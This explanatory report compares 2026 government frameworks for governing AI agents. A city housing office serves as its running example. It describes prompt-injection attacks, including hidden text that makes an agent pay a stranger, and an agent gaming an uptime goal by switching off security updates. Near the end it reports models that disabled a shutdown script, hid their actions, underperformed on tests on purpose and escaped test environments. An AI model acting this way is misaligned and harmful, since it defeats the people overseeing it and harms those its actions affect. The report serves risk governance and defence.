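# Government Safety and Trust Frameworks for AI Agents: Controls, Legal Force and Evidence

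## AI agents and the government documents about them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with limited human direction by choosing several actions and carrying them out with software tools. A chatbot can tell a customer how refunds work, but an agent can look up the payment, conclude that the company owes the money, and send the refund.

In January 2026, Singapore became the first government to publish a framework for AI agents, meaning a set of recommended or required practices for managing their risks. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued joint guidance in May, and China issued policy guidelines a week later. In October, three US bodies published practices for handling incidents that agents cause. The documents overlap a good deal, but they were written for different readers and use different terms. Singapore uses "AI agent", while the US government has officially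 used "SI agent", where SI stands for "super intelligence", since September 2026.

### From a model to an agent

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file or send an email. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in ordinary software called a harness, which gives the model tools, memory, instructions and limits. American officials call the harness "scaffolding software".

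The two parts work in a loop. The harness sends the model the goal, standing instructions and a list of available tools, each with a short description. The model replies with text in an agreed format that names a tool and the inputs for it. The harness checks the request against its limits, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it. The model chooses each action, but only the harness can carry it out, so an organisation that cannot change the model can still change what the agent can do.

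The six agencies' joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), divides an agent system into the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a database search or a bank transfer. Memory is what the harness stores between steps or sessions and later feeds back to the model. Permissions are the access rights attached to the agent's accounts. The agencies tie risk directly to permissions, since an agent can do about as much damage as they allow. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a job. The law firm Reed Smith notes in its summary of the guidance that each agent in a multi-agent system has its own model, inputs, tools, permissions and memory, so the number of things to secure grows with every agent added.

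### A housing office as an example

Suppose that a city housing office uses an AI agent to handle applications for subsidised flats. The agent reads applications and the attached documents, looks up records, writes to applicants and refunds application fees. The company that trained the model and the company that built the agent around it are both developers. The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own service.

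The office gives the agent the goal of processing new applications and refunding any fees the office owes, but doesn't specify the steps. The agent opens one applicant's form, finds that a payslip is missing, checks whether the office already has one, and writes to the applicant to ask for it. When the payslip arrives three weeks later, the agent needs its memory to connect it to the request. The agent also finds that another applicant paid the same fee twice and refunds one payment. For this work, the agent needs permission to read residents' records, change case files, send mail from the office's address and release money from an account.

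*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) reports that nearly all governments in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, have adopted AI in some form. The group's members, who come from administrations in different parts of the world and write for themselves rather than for the OECD, describe a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step. The members expect agents to develop differently in each country because legal frameworks, administrative traditions and technical capacities differ. The one judgement they share is that agents could be of real value to public services, but that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. This concern is especially serious in the public sector, because its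 services include benefits, licences, emergency help and justice, and because an applicant whom the housing agent treats wrongly cannot take the claim to a competing housing office.

### Why rules for text generators fit badly

Much of the earlier guidance on generative AI concerned whether a system's text is false, biased, harmful or copied. Such rules are based on the assumption that a person can check the output before it has consequences. A clerk can throw away a mistaken refund letter drafted by a chatbot, but if an agent has already paid the refund, the office has to get its money back. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information argued for new guidance because agents that update customer databases or make payments could take unauthorised or erroneous actions.

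Errors also accumulate over a chain of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake (0.99 to the power of 20), and about a 61% chance of completing 50. Real agents can do better or worse than this. They sometimes notice and correct a mistake, but an early mistake can also cause later ones, because each step relies on earlier results. The housing agent could misread a date of birth, open the file of another person with the same name, and then carry out the remaining steps correctly for the wrong resident.

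The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a longer version with several agents. A small flaw in coordination makes the agents plan the same work repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Partial failures then cause some agents to invent results, which later agents accept as true. One agent then selects a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system. No single bug explains the outcome. A rule that tests each output for accuracy would catch some of these failures but miss how they combine.

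A third difficulty is that material the agent reads can redirect it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material. The attack works because a model receives its operator's orders, a user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has no dependable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They call the attack indirect prompt injection when the instructions arrive through an outside source such as a web search. In the housing office, an applicant could add instructions in white text on a white page, which the agent would read but a clerk would not see. The instructions could be to mark the file complete and pay a refund to a certain account.

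The harm then depends on the agent's permissions, because the attacker acts through the agent. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little authority gets a trusted system to use its own. An attacker can do this without hidden text. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has broad write access, even though the insider is not allowed to delete logs.

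Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. The agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. A housing agent told to clear the backlog could reject every incomplete application without asking applicants for the missing papers.

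Governments could build on existing security practice. The six agencies argue against treating AI security as a separate discipline, because AI systems run on software and hardware and communicate over networks. Long-established measures therefore apply to them, including least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task requires. The same agencies concede that governance designed for human staff does not always carry over to agents, and that security tools and standards for agents are immature. Both points seem right. A housing office, for example, already knows how to restrict an account, but it has much less experience with an account holder that may follow instructions in the documents it processes.

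### How governments define an agent

Singapore's framework comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the city-state's digital sector. Its definition of agentic AI, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*, covers systems that can work out a series of steps towards a user's goal and then carry them out. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the three bodies behind China's guidelines instead list abilities, defining an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution.

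American definitions of AI agents have become more detailed over the year. In February, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme to promote common technical standards, described agents only as "capable of autonomous actions". In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covered both behaviour and construction. Under this definition, an agent interacts with an environment, receives information and autonomously carries out actions to pursue a specified goal. It typically consists of at least one generative model and the scaffolding software that gives it tools.

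NSA and CISA also helped to write the six-agency guidance, whose definition puts more weight on how little the user specifies. Under this definition, agentic systems differ from ordinary LLM systems because they accomplish "underspecified objectives", act autonomously and make long-term plans. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's notice announcing the guidance, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, shortens the definition to agents that use LLMs to reason, plan, decide and act without human intervention.

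All of these definitions combine action with autonomy, and all of them cover the housing agent. They differ on whether an agent needs a generative model. A warehouse robot that plans its own routes without one fits the Singaporean and Chinese definitions reasonably well, but the six agencies wrote primarily about LLM-based systems, and the October definition treats a generative model as typical. Only the OECD generally reserves the term "agentic AI systems" for several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and work towards complex objectives over long periods, so the housing office's single agent would be an agent but not an agentic system. A script that refunds every duplicate payment by a fixed rule falls outside every definition because it acts but makes no decisions. A wide range of products falls between the script and the housing agent, and no definition includes a measure of how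 much autonomy is enough.

### "Super intelligence" and the centre at NIST

The title of the October document follows a new US government usage in which "superintelligence" means AI of any kind, whereas in research writing it usually means machines that surpass people. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal departments to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". He had proposed the change at the United Nations the week before, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then polled his followers on social media, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior" intelligence.

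The order changes the terminology but not the law. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean whatever the existing federal statute defines as AI, which is machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, points out that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are unless Congress or an agency amends them. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received 60 days to propose a statutory definition of SI. Until the law changes, organisations have to manage two terms for the same systems, "SI" in federal papers and "AI" in state laws, contracts and vendor questionnaires. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, considers this the practical problem for people who run compliance programmes. NIST's website uses both terms.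 Its long-standing topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

NIST's specialist centre has changed its name twice. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dropping "safety" in 2025 reflected a new administration's change of emphasis, and the 2026 name uses the executive order's vocabulary. As CAISI, the centre developed methods for assessing AI security, tested models for weaknesses and worked with industry on voluntary standards, according to CIO Dive. The NSA has a counterpart, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center.

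The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set or the operator's oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker ordered it. If a hidden line in an application makes the housing agent pay a stranger, that is not primarily a control incident. It is a control incident if the agent finds a supervisor's password in a case file and uses it to get through the backlog faster. The agencies distinguish the term from the older "cybersecurity incident", in which a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The same event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another organisation's computers without instructions. A control incident may also be an unauthorised payment or an unauthorised movement of a machine.

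### The stages of an agent's life

The frameworks are easiest to compare along an agent's lifecycle, the stages from first plan to retirement. For the housing office these would run roughly as follows:

- **Planning:** the city decides which parts of the job an agent should do at all, and what it may decide without a clerk.
- **Building:** the supplier chooses a model, writes the harness and connects the records and the payment system.
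- **Testing:** staff try the agent on old or invented applications, including some that contain hidden instructions.
- **Deployment:** the agent gets real accounts and real applicants, perhaps in one district at first.
- **Operation:** the office watches what the agent does, answers complaints and steps in when something goes wrong.
- **Change:** the supplier swaps in a newer model or adds a tool, so that earlier test results may no longer hold.
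- **Retirement:** the office switches the agent off, closes its accounts and decides what to keep of its memory and logs.

No government divides the lifecycle in exactly this way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners group their advice under designing, developing, deploying and operating, with no heading for change or retirement. IMDA organises its framework by type of measure, though it calls for technical controls throughout the lifecycle. The October practices follow the course of an incident, from preparation and detection through response and recovery to reporting. Most of these steps belong to the operating stage as defined here, but the practices are meant first for agents still in training or evaluation, before any housing office has bought them.

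### The main documents

Later writers draw on three general instruments that predate the agent frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act. None treats agents as a separate category, though all can apply to an agent as an AI system.

Singapore launched its framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026 and presented it as the first in the world to guide enterprises on deploying agents. It builds on a general model framework from 2020. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, describes it as a best-practice guide useful to any organisation considering agents. IMDA treats the framework as a living document and updated it to version 1.5 on 20 May. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, the new version draws on feedback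 from more than 60 organisations. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the revision added best practices and real case studies on topics such as multi-agent systems, agents bought from third parties, and automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a system too much because it has usually been right.

CISA (2026) and its five partner agencies released their joint guidance on 1 May. China's Implementation Opinions followed on 8 May. Unlike the other agent documents, they promote the industry as well as addressing safety and security, with 19 typical uses in fields from scientific research to social governance. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out in September. This series, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, began in 2024, covers AI in general.

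The US key practices of October are part of a larger programme. On 2 November NIST released IR 8621, a report on a workshop in May where more than 400 participants discussed AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes future work that includes updating NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and dividing duties more clearly among model developers, deployers and users.

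Elsewhere, agents mostly come under general AI guidance or data protection law. Australia, which led the six-agency text, also has its national Guidance for AI Adoption, and India has its AI Governance Guidelines, both from late 2025. Japan has AI Guidelines for Business. South Korea has gone further by passing a statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on the same day Singapore launched its framework. Data protection regulators in Britain (the ICO), France (the CNIL) and Spain (the AEPD) have published commentary specifically on agents.

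| Document | Issuer | Date | Addressed to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, US | January 2023 | Organisations that build or use AI | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, international standards bodies | December 2023 | Organisations that build, provide or use AI | Voluntary standard, open to certification |
| AI Guidelines for Business | Japanese government | April 2024, revised since | AI developers, providers and business users | Voluntary |
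| AI Act | European Union | In force August 2024 | Mainly providers and deployers of AI | Binding, in phases |
| Guidance for AI Adoption | National AI Centre, Australia | October 2025 | Organisations adopting AI | Voluntary |
| AI Governance Guidelines | Indian government | November 2025 | Public bodies and industry | Voluntary |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | In force January 2026 | AI businesses | Binding |
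| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA, Singapore | January 2026; version 1.5 in May | Organisations deploying agents, their own or bought in | Voluntary |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Advisory |
| Implementation Opinions on AI agents | Cyberspace Administration and two other Chinese bodies | May 2026 | Public authorities and the agent industry | Policy guidelines |
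| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 series, China | September 2026 | AI developers, providers and users | Guidance |
| *Governing with agentic AI* | OECD working group | September 2026 | Governments that use agents | Members' own views |
| *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* | NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Organisations training or evaluating highly capable agents | Voluntary |
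| Commentary on agents | ICO, CNIL and AEPD | 2026 | Organisations that handle personal data | Regulators' commentary |

The column of addressees matters because the documents were written for different audiences. Singapore's framework is relevant to a housing office in any country, since IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, including agents they buy. The six agencies wrote for everyone from designer to operator. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for the companies that train and evaluate the most capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and add only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. Much of the October document therefore describes precautions that the city's suppliers should have taken before it received the agent.

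## Grading risk and deciding what an agent may do alone

Most of the frameworks begin with what an organisation should do before building an agent, which is to estimate how much harm the agent could do and then decide how much it may do without a person. Potential harm and autonomy are easy to confuse. An agent that only looks up bus timetables can act with complete freedom and do almost no harm. But an agent that can release public money remains risky even if a clerk confirms every payment, because the clerk may miss its mistakes.

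Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its "autonomy". The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for using them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

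IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from most to least. At the first level, the agent proposes actions and a person reviews and approves each one. At the second, the agent and the person work together. The agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only after failures or for critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the agent acts without approval and people at most audit its actions afterwards.

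### Singapore's four dimensions

IMDA focuses on agents built on generative models, though it acknowledges that others use fixed rules or different kinds of neural network. It divides its advice into four dimensions.

The first is to assess and bound the risks upfront. The organisation decides whether the job suits an agent, then limits what the agent can access. The second is to make people meaningfully accountable. A housing office would write down what its managers, product team, security staff and clerks are each responsible for, set the supplier's duties by contract, and choose the points at which the agent must wait for a person.

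The third dimension is technical controls, from design to operation. These include testing whether the agent completes tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly, then releasing it gradually and monitoring it continuously. The fourth is end-user responsibility. The office tells users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they must do themselves. It also trains its clerks and maintains their skill in assessing applications, since they may have to correct the agent or do its work when it is offline.

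IMDA expects organisations to go through the four dimensions repeatedly. If monitoring turns up an anomaly, they should reassess the risk and, where necessary, restrict the agent further.

The framework lists five kinds of harmful outcome, and all of them could occur in the housing office. The agent could refund the wrong person (an erroneous action) or reject an application without the sign-off that office policy requires (an unauthorised one). It could ask applicants with foreign names for extra papers more often than other applicants (a biased one). It could disclose someone's payslip, or overload the records system with requests so that it stops working for everyone.

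IMDA adds that agents can act faster than their supervisors can notice a problem, and that several agents can interfere with each other. In one example, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Researchers are still studying how far such systems create new kinds of risk.

### Ten factors for severity and likelihood

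IMDA assesses risk by impact (how severe the harm would be) and likelihood, and lists five factors for each. Access to external systems is a factor in both. An agent with such access can leak data to outsiders or overload their systems, which increases the impact, and it can read hostile material there, which makes failure more likely. The last column of the table applies the factors to the housing agent.

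| Factor | Affects | What raises the risk | The housing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Little tolerance for error; important processes depend on the agent | An error can cost a household a flat |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Personal or confidential data, especially if the agent remembers it between sessions | Payslips and residents' records, remembered for weeks |
| Access to external systems | Impact | The agent can leak data to them or disrupt them | Sends mail and payments outside the office |
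| Scope of actions | Impact | The agent can change things as well as read them; it has many tools | Changes files, writes letters, pays refunds |
| Reversibility | Impact | Actions are hard to undo or create obligations | Letters and refunds are hard to take back |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | The agent plans its own steps | The office sets the goal but not the steps |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Many steps, or difficult analysis at each one | Several steps, with housing rules to interpret |
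| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | The agent reads material that its deployer does not control | Reads documents that strangers upload |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | The deployer has limited visibility and control | Runs on a supplier's model and harness |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents, joint decisions or feedback loops | One agent, so low |

The agent does badly on nearly every row, including some that a manager might expect to be harmless. IMDA uses emails to outside parties as its example of an action that is hard to reverse, whereas a meeting is easy to reschedule. The agent's power to write to applicants therefore counts against it, even though it seems minor next to paying refunds.

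IMDA gives the factors in the table no points or weights, sets no threshold above which an organisation must abandon a project, and says that the list is not exhaustive. The assessment produces a profile of the agent, which the organisation then weighs against the expected benefits. Sometimes ordinary software is the right choice. For example, if two payments match exactly, a fixed script can refund one of them without interpreting anything.

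IMDA recommends threat modelling to make the assessment more rigorous. A team works out the specific steps an attacker could take. In one method, taint tracing, the team maps every workflow and follows untrusted data through it. In the housing office, the trace would start at a PDF that an applicant uploads. Its text enters the model's input, may stay in the agent's memory, and can influence the next request to the payment tool. The team can then look for a place along that path to stop the untrusted text from affecting payments.

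### Bounding the agent before anyone builds it

Once an organisation has chosen a suitable job for an agent, IMDA recommends reducing the risk by design. The agent should have least-privilege access to tools and data. For jobs that follow a process, it should use a standard operating procedure instead of inventing its own steps. To limit how far a malfunction can spread, the organisation should have a way to take the agent offline and should confine risky work, such as running code, to a self-contained environment with little access to networks or data.

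These limits change the profile in the table. If the housing office fixes the order of the steps, autonomy falls. If the agent can prepare a refund but has no access to the payment system, the scope of its actions shrinks and its remaining actions become easier to undo. IMDA prefers limits that work the same way every time. An instruction in the prompt not to use the payment tool works only if the model follows it, whereas an access control blocks the call whatever the model produces. An organisation that has to rely on the weaker kind of limit should add monitoring or human review.

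Some risk always remains after these measures, and IMDA leaves it to the organisation to decide whether it is tolerable. The organisation can decide this separately for each type of task. Dayos, a company in the framework's case studies, grades each type of IT request, so its agent resets passwords on its own but never touches security settings. The housing office could likewise let its agent check on its own whether an application is complete, but bar it from handling refusals.

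IMDA extended this first stage in version 1.5 of the framework. It added two of the ten factors, system complexity and the use of outside suppliers, as well as the section on systemic and multi-agent risks. It also now counts controls and logging among the core components of an agent, alongside the model, instructions, memory and tools. Additions to later stages include an overview of how to choose between limits in the software and limits in the prompt, advice on monitoring how often people override an agent, and recommendations for managing changes to a system.

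The new version also applies the whole framework to an example, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with limited security controls. IMDA advises against deploying OpenClaw unmodified in critical systems and suggests using several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent.

### China's three kinds of decision

China's Implementation Opinions of May 2026 approach autonomy through individual decisions. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the Cyberspace Administration and its two partner bodies want clear boundaries between three kinds:

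- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises it;
- decisions that the agent may make by itself.

Even when the agent decides alone, users keep the right to know and the final say, and the agent may not exceed the authority they gave it. Singapore's four degrees of involvement describe how a person and an agent share a workflow, while the Chinese categories are based on who is entitled to decide. The two overlap in practice, because a decision that needs the user's authorisation is much like a step that needs approval. However, a user could also authorise a whole class of decisions in advance.

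The Opinions do not assign particular decisions to the three categories. Geopolitechs lists questions this leaves for product designers, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, submit government forms or approve loans. In a public office, it is also unclear who counts as the "user". The user of a shopping app both authorises a purchase and pays for it, but in the housing office the clerk operates the agent and the applicant lives with the result. If "user" means the clerk, the applicant has no say over the agent's decisions. If it means the applicant, the final say cannot extend to the decision itself, because applicants cannot award themselves subsidised flats. The right to know would make sense for both of them.

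A second provision grades agents by application scenario and potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant regulators decide which uses are allowed and apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

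The same document also promotes agents in 19 scenarios, including government services, courts, public safety, finance and health care. In government services, the authorities want to explore agents that help with administrative approvals, advise the public around the clock, and tell people about benefits before they apply.

A scenario can therefore be both a priority and strictly regulated. The Opinions don't list the sensitive sectors, but they support mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security. Geopolitechs expects agents for government approvals to face much heavier filing, testing and auditing than ordinary office agents, and sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". This is an interpretation, though the text supports it fairly well. The Opinions describe agents as assisting with approvals, which suggests that an official still makes the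 decision.

### The grading principles in Framework 3.0

China's standards committee, TC260, addressed grading again in September in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which bases the level of a risk on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Organisations then choose measures to match that level. TC260 drafted the document with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

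Appendix 1 contains the grading principles. Version 2.0, from 2025, already used the same three dimensions. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, reports that version 2.0 had five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 puts more weight on grading and on matching measures to the level of risk, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster 央广网.

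Appendix 2 contains a separate risk management framework for agents, which is three times as long as the general grading principles. In the main text, TC260 sorts the security risks of agents into four groups. The first is identity and permissions, such as when someone hijacks an agent's credentials or an organisation gives it too much authority. The second is reasoning and planning, such as when the agent misunderstands what a person wants or an attacker replaces its goal. The third is the tools an agent calls, including tools that return poisoned data. The fourth is memory, which can be distorted, contaminated or stolen.

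In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a television interview, the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains why agents now have a separate heading. Earlier internet rules mostly dealt with behaviour and information that people brought from the physical world into a virtual one, but an agent's actions in software can also change things outside it.

Two of TC260's three dimensions, scale and level of intelligence, have no direct equivalent among IMDA's factors. On scale, IMDA considers how many business processes depend on an agent, but does not list the number of people the agent affects. A city that processes 200 applications a year and one that processes 200,000 could therefore have the same profile under IMDA's factors, while the second would rank higher on TC260's scale dimension. On intelligence, IMDA considers how freely an agent acts and how hard its task is, but not how capable its model is.

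### A scale that grades protection

A third Chinese scheme can easily be mistaken for a scale of autonomy. On 10 June 2026, Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, published a guide to grading the security of assistant agents. Its main partner was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which AI Safety in China, a newsletter, describes as a key think tank under the industry ministry. 曹 and 向 (2026), in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, describe five levels:

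- **L1, basic:** the product meets minimum compliance requirements and has basic protection.
- **L2, advanced:** it adds stronger controls and basic auditing, and can resist ordinary risks.
- **L3, autonomous:** protection covers the whole lifecycle and can resist medium to high-level risks.
- **L4, collaborative:** protection extends to work with other agents, devices and organisations.
- **L5, self-governing:** several layers of defence and traceable auditing can resist advanced, persistent attackers.

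The levels measure how well a product is protected, although the names "autonomous" and "self-governing" suggest that they measure how much freedom an agent has. They therefore run in the opposite direction to a risk scale. L5 products are the safest, whereas the fifth level in TC260's version 2.0 was an extremely serious risk. A buyer has to judge the risk of the job first and then choose a product with enough protection for it. An expert who worked on the guide says that helping buyers do this is its purpose.

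The requirements cover the agent's operation from input to action. They include defences against prompt injection, separation between sessions in memory, a gateway that controls access to tools, and human review of high-risk operations. Sensitive sectors have additional rules. In government, data must stay within its permitted domain, the agent must use the unified identity system, and its content must go through ideological security checks and human review. In finance, a person must review every operation that moves funds, and in health care the agent may not replace a licensed doctor. Assessors check documents and configurations, then attack the system in penetration tests.

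These requirements are more specific than those in most risk scales, and assessors can test for many of them. But Xinhuanet has an interest in the outcome. 曹 and 向 report that the guide stresses the importance of an authoritative knowledge base, and the announcement presents Xinhua's own news archive as one.

### The housing agent under each scheme

The published criteria are specific enough to estimate how the housing agent would fare, though an official assessor could disagree with any of these estimates.

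| Scheme | What it grades | Likely result for the housing agent | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Severity and likelihood of harm in one deployment | High risk as first planned; possibly tolerable with tight limits | Fewer tools, fixed steps, more approvals |
| Opinions: decision authority | Each decision | Official decides on flats; agent needs authorisation for refunds; agent may check for missing papers alone | Boundaries that the authorities set later |
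| Opinions: tiered governance | Scenario and potential impact | Probably the stricter tier, as a government service | A move to internal office work |
| Framework 3.0 | Scenario, intelligence and scale | Raised by the scenario, moderated by use in a single city | A more capable model, or national use |
| June 2026 guide | Protection built into the product | No risk grade; perhaps an L3 product with the extra government rules | Better or worse safeguards |

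The results differ most once the city redesigns the agent. Suppose the city removes the refund tool, fixes the order of the steps and limits the agent to preparing letters for a clerk to send. Under Singapore's framework, impact and likelihood both fall, and the city can reasonably conclude that it may go ahead. Under the Chinese Opinions, the smaller potential impact should count in the agent's favour, but the agent still works in a government service that decides who gets a home. If regulators treat that sector as sensitive, they determine whether the use is permissible and what filing or testing it needs.

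Singapore's approach rewards careful design, because every limit on the agent improves its risk profile, but it leaves the grading to the organisation that wants to deploy the agent. The Chinese approach gives an outside authority a say in the grading. But if officials relied on sector alone, they would put an agent that gives out opening hours in the same tier as one that ranks applicants by need.

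If the agent were moved to a national housing system, with the same tools and the same work for each applicant, the comparison would be reversed. Most of IMDA's factors would stay the same, while TC260's third dimension would reflect that an error in interpreting one rule could now affect the whole country. TC260's criterion seems better here because an agent repeats its mistakes consistently, whereas many clerks would make different ones.

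### Whether two assessors would agree

A grade is useful for comparing agents only if different people would give the same agent roughly the same grade. Singapore's framework makes that difficult because it provides factors but no method for combining them. In its own case studies, for example, Dayos sorts tasks into three tiers by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight, while the pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency. Each scheme may work well inside its own company, but nobody could translate a grade from one into the other.

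Scoring risks numerically helps only a little. *For AI Developers*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, includes a worked example for a fact-checking agent. It multiplies each risk's impact by its likelihood and assumes the organisation has set a relevance threshold of 9 (3 × 3). Suppose two housing officials use this method, with scales from 1 to 5, to assess the risk that hidden text in an application triggers a refund. They agree that the impact is 4. One thinks applicants will rarely try it and rates the likelihood 2, for a score of 8. The other rates it 3, for a score of 12. Only the second score exceeds the threshold, so the result depends on a one-point difference in likelihood, which a new service has no data to estimate.

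Multiplying impact by likelihood can also rank a severe but rare harm below a milder, more frequent one. A failure that wrongly evicts a family might score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, giving 5, while misaddressed letters might score 3 and 4, giving 12. An office that looked only at the scores would work on the letters first. Because the organisation also sets the threshold, two cities could agree on every score and still reach opposite decisions.

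Outside checks could reduce the differences. The Chinese official Li Yangchun describes in the 央广网 report a system that combines company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. An outside verifier who sees many housing agents can at least notice when one city's scores are unusually low. But Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre says in the same report that routine professional testing still has gaps, including in testing the strength of safety guardrails. Without such tests, a verifier would also have to rely largely on judgement.

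Organisations would probably agree more often on the facts about an agent than on its risk level. They can check whether it can send a payment, whether it reads documents from strangers, and whether a clerk can cancel its action within a day. Most of the factors in IMDA's list can be checked in this way, which is a reason to publish the facts along with any grade.

### A new model in the same job

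None of IMDA's ten factors covers how capable the model is. If the supplier replaced the housing agent's model with a more capable one, and the agent still had the same tools, followed the same procedure and handled the same applications, someone who filled in the factors again would write nearly the same answers.

The risk could still have risen or fallen. If the new model gets each step right 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the chance of at least one mistake in the earlier 20-step example falls from about 18% to about 2%. But the model may also be better at finding unforeseen routes to its goal. An assessment based on permissions relies on the agent staying within them, and TC260's framework gives reasons to doubt that it will. The framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that hid their actions or deliberately performed worse after recognising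 a test, and models that exploited flaws in a test environment to escape it and enter real systems.

Computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms restrict most agents, but how well they work depends partly on the model. A permission system with an undiscovered flaw may be adequate for one model but not for its successor. The cases above also bear on a disagreement that Geopolitechs described in May, when many Chinese experts considered loss-of-control scenarios overstated because people could always impose such hard limits.

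TC260's "level of intelligence" is meant to count directly towards the grade, so a large enough improvement in the model should lead to a new assessment even if the use stays the same. The criterion is hard to apply because a general increase in capability is a poor guide to how an agent will handle housing applications. In the 央广网 report, Li Yangchun proposes to keep adjusting the content, scope and scenarios of tests as the technology develops. IMDA achieves something similar through procedure, asking organisations to reassess when monitoring shows something unexpected. Version 1.5 adds change management because a small change can have large effects in a complex system.

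Both methods require the deployer to know that the model has changed. A city that buys its agent from a supplier may not know, which is one reason for IMDA's new factor on outside suppliers. The housing office could therefore record the model version as part of the grade and contractually require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model. It should also check what the old grade depended on. If the agent was low-risk because it had no connection to the payment system, that reason still applies after most updates. If it was low-risk because the previous model reliably followed an instruction not to pay refunds, the office has to test the new model before relying on the grade again.

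## Identity, permissions and containment

A limit that must still apply after the model is replaced has to be enforced outside the model, in the harness, the accounts or the network. The fullest official list of such limits is in the six-agency guidance of May 2026, led by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security methods and standards mature.

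### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

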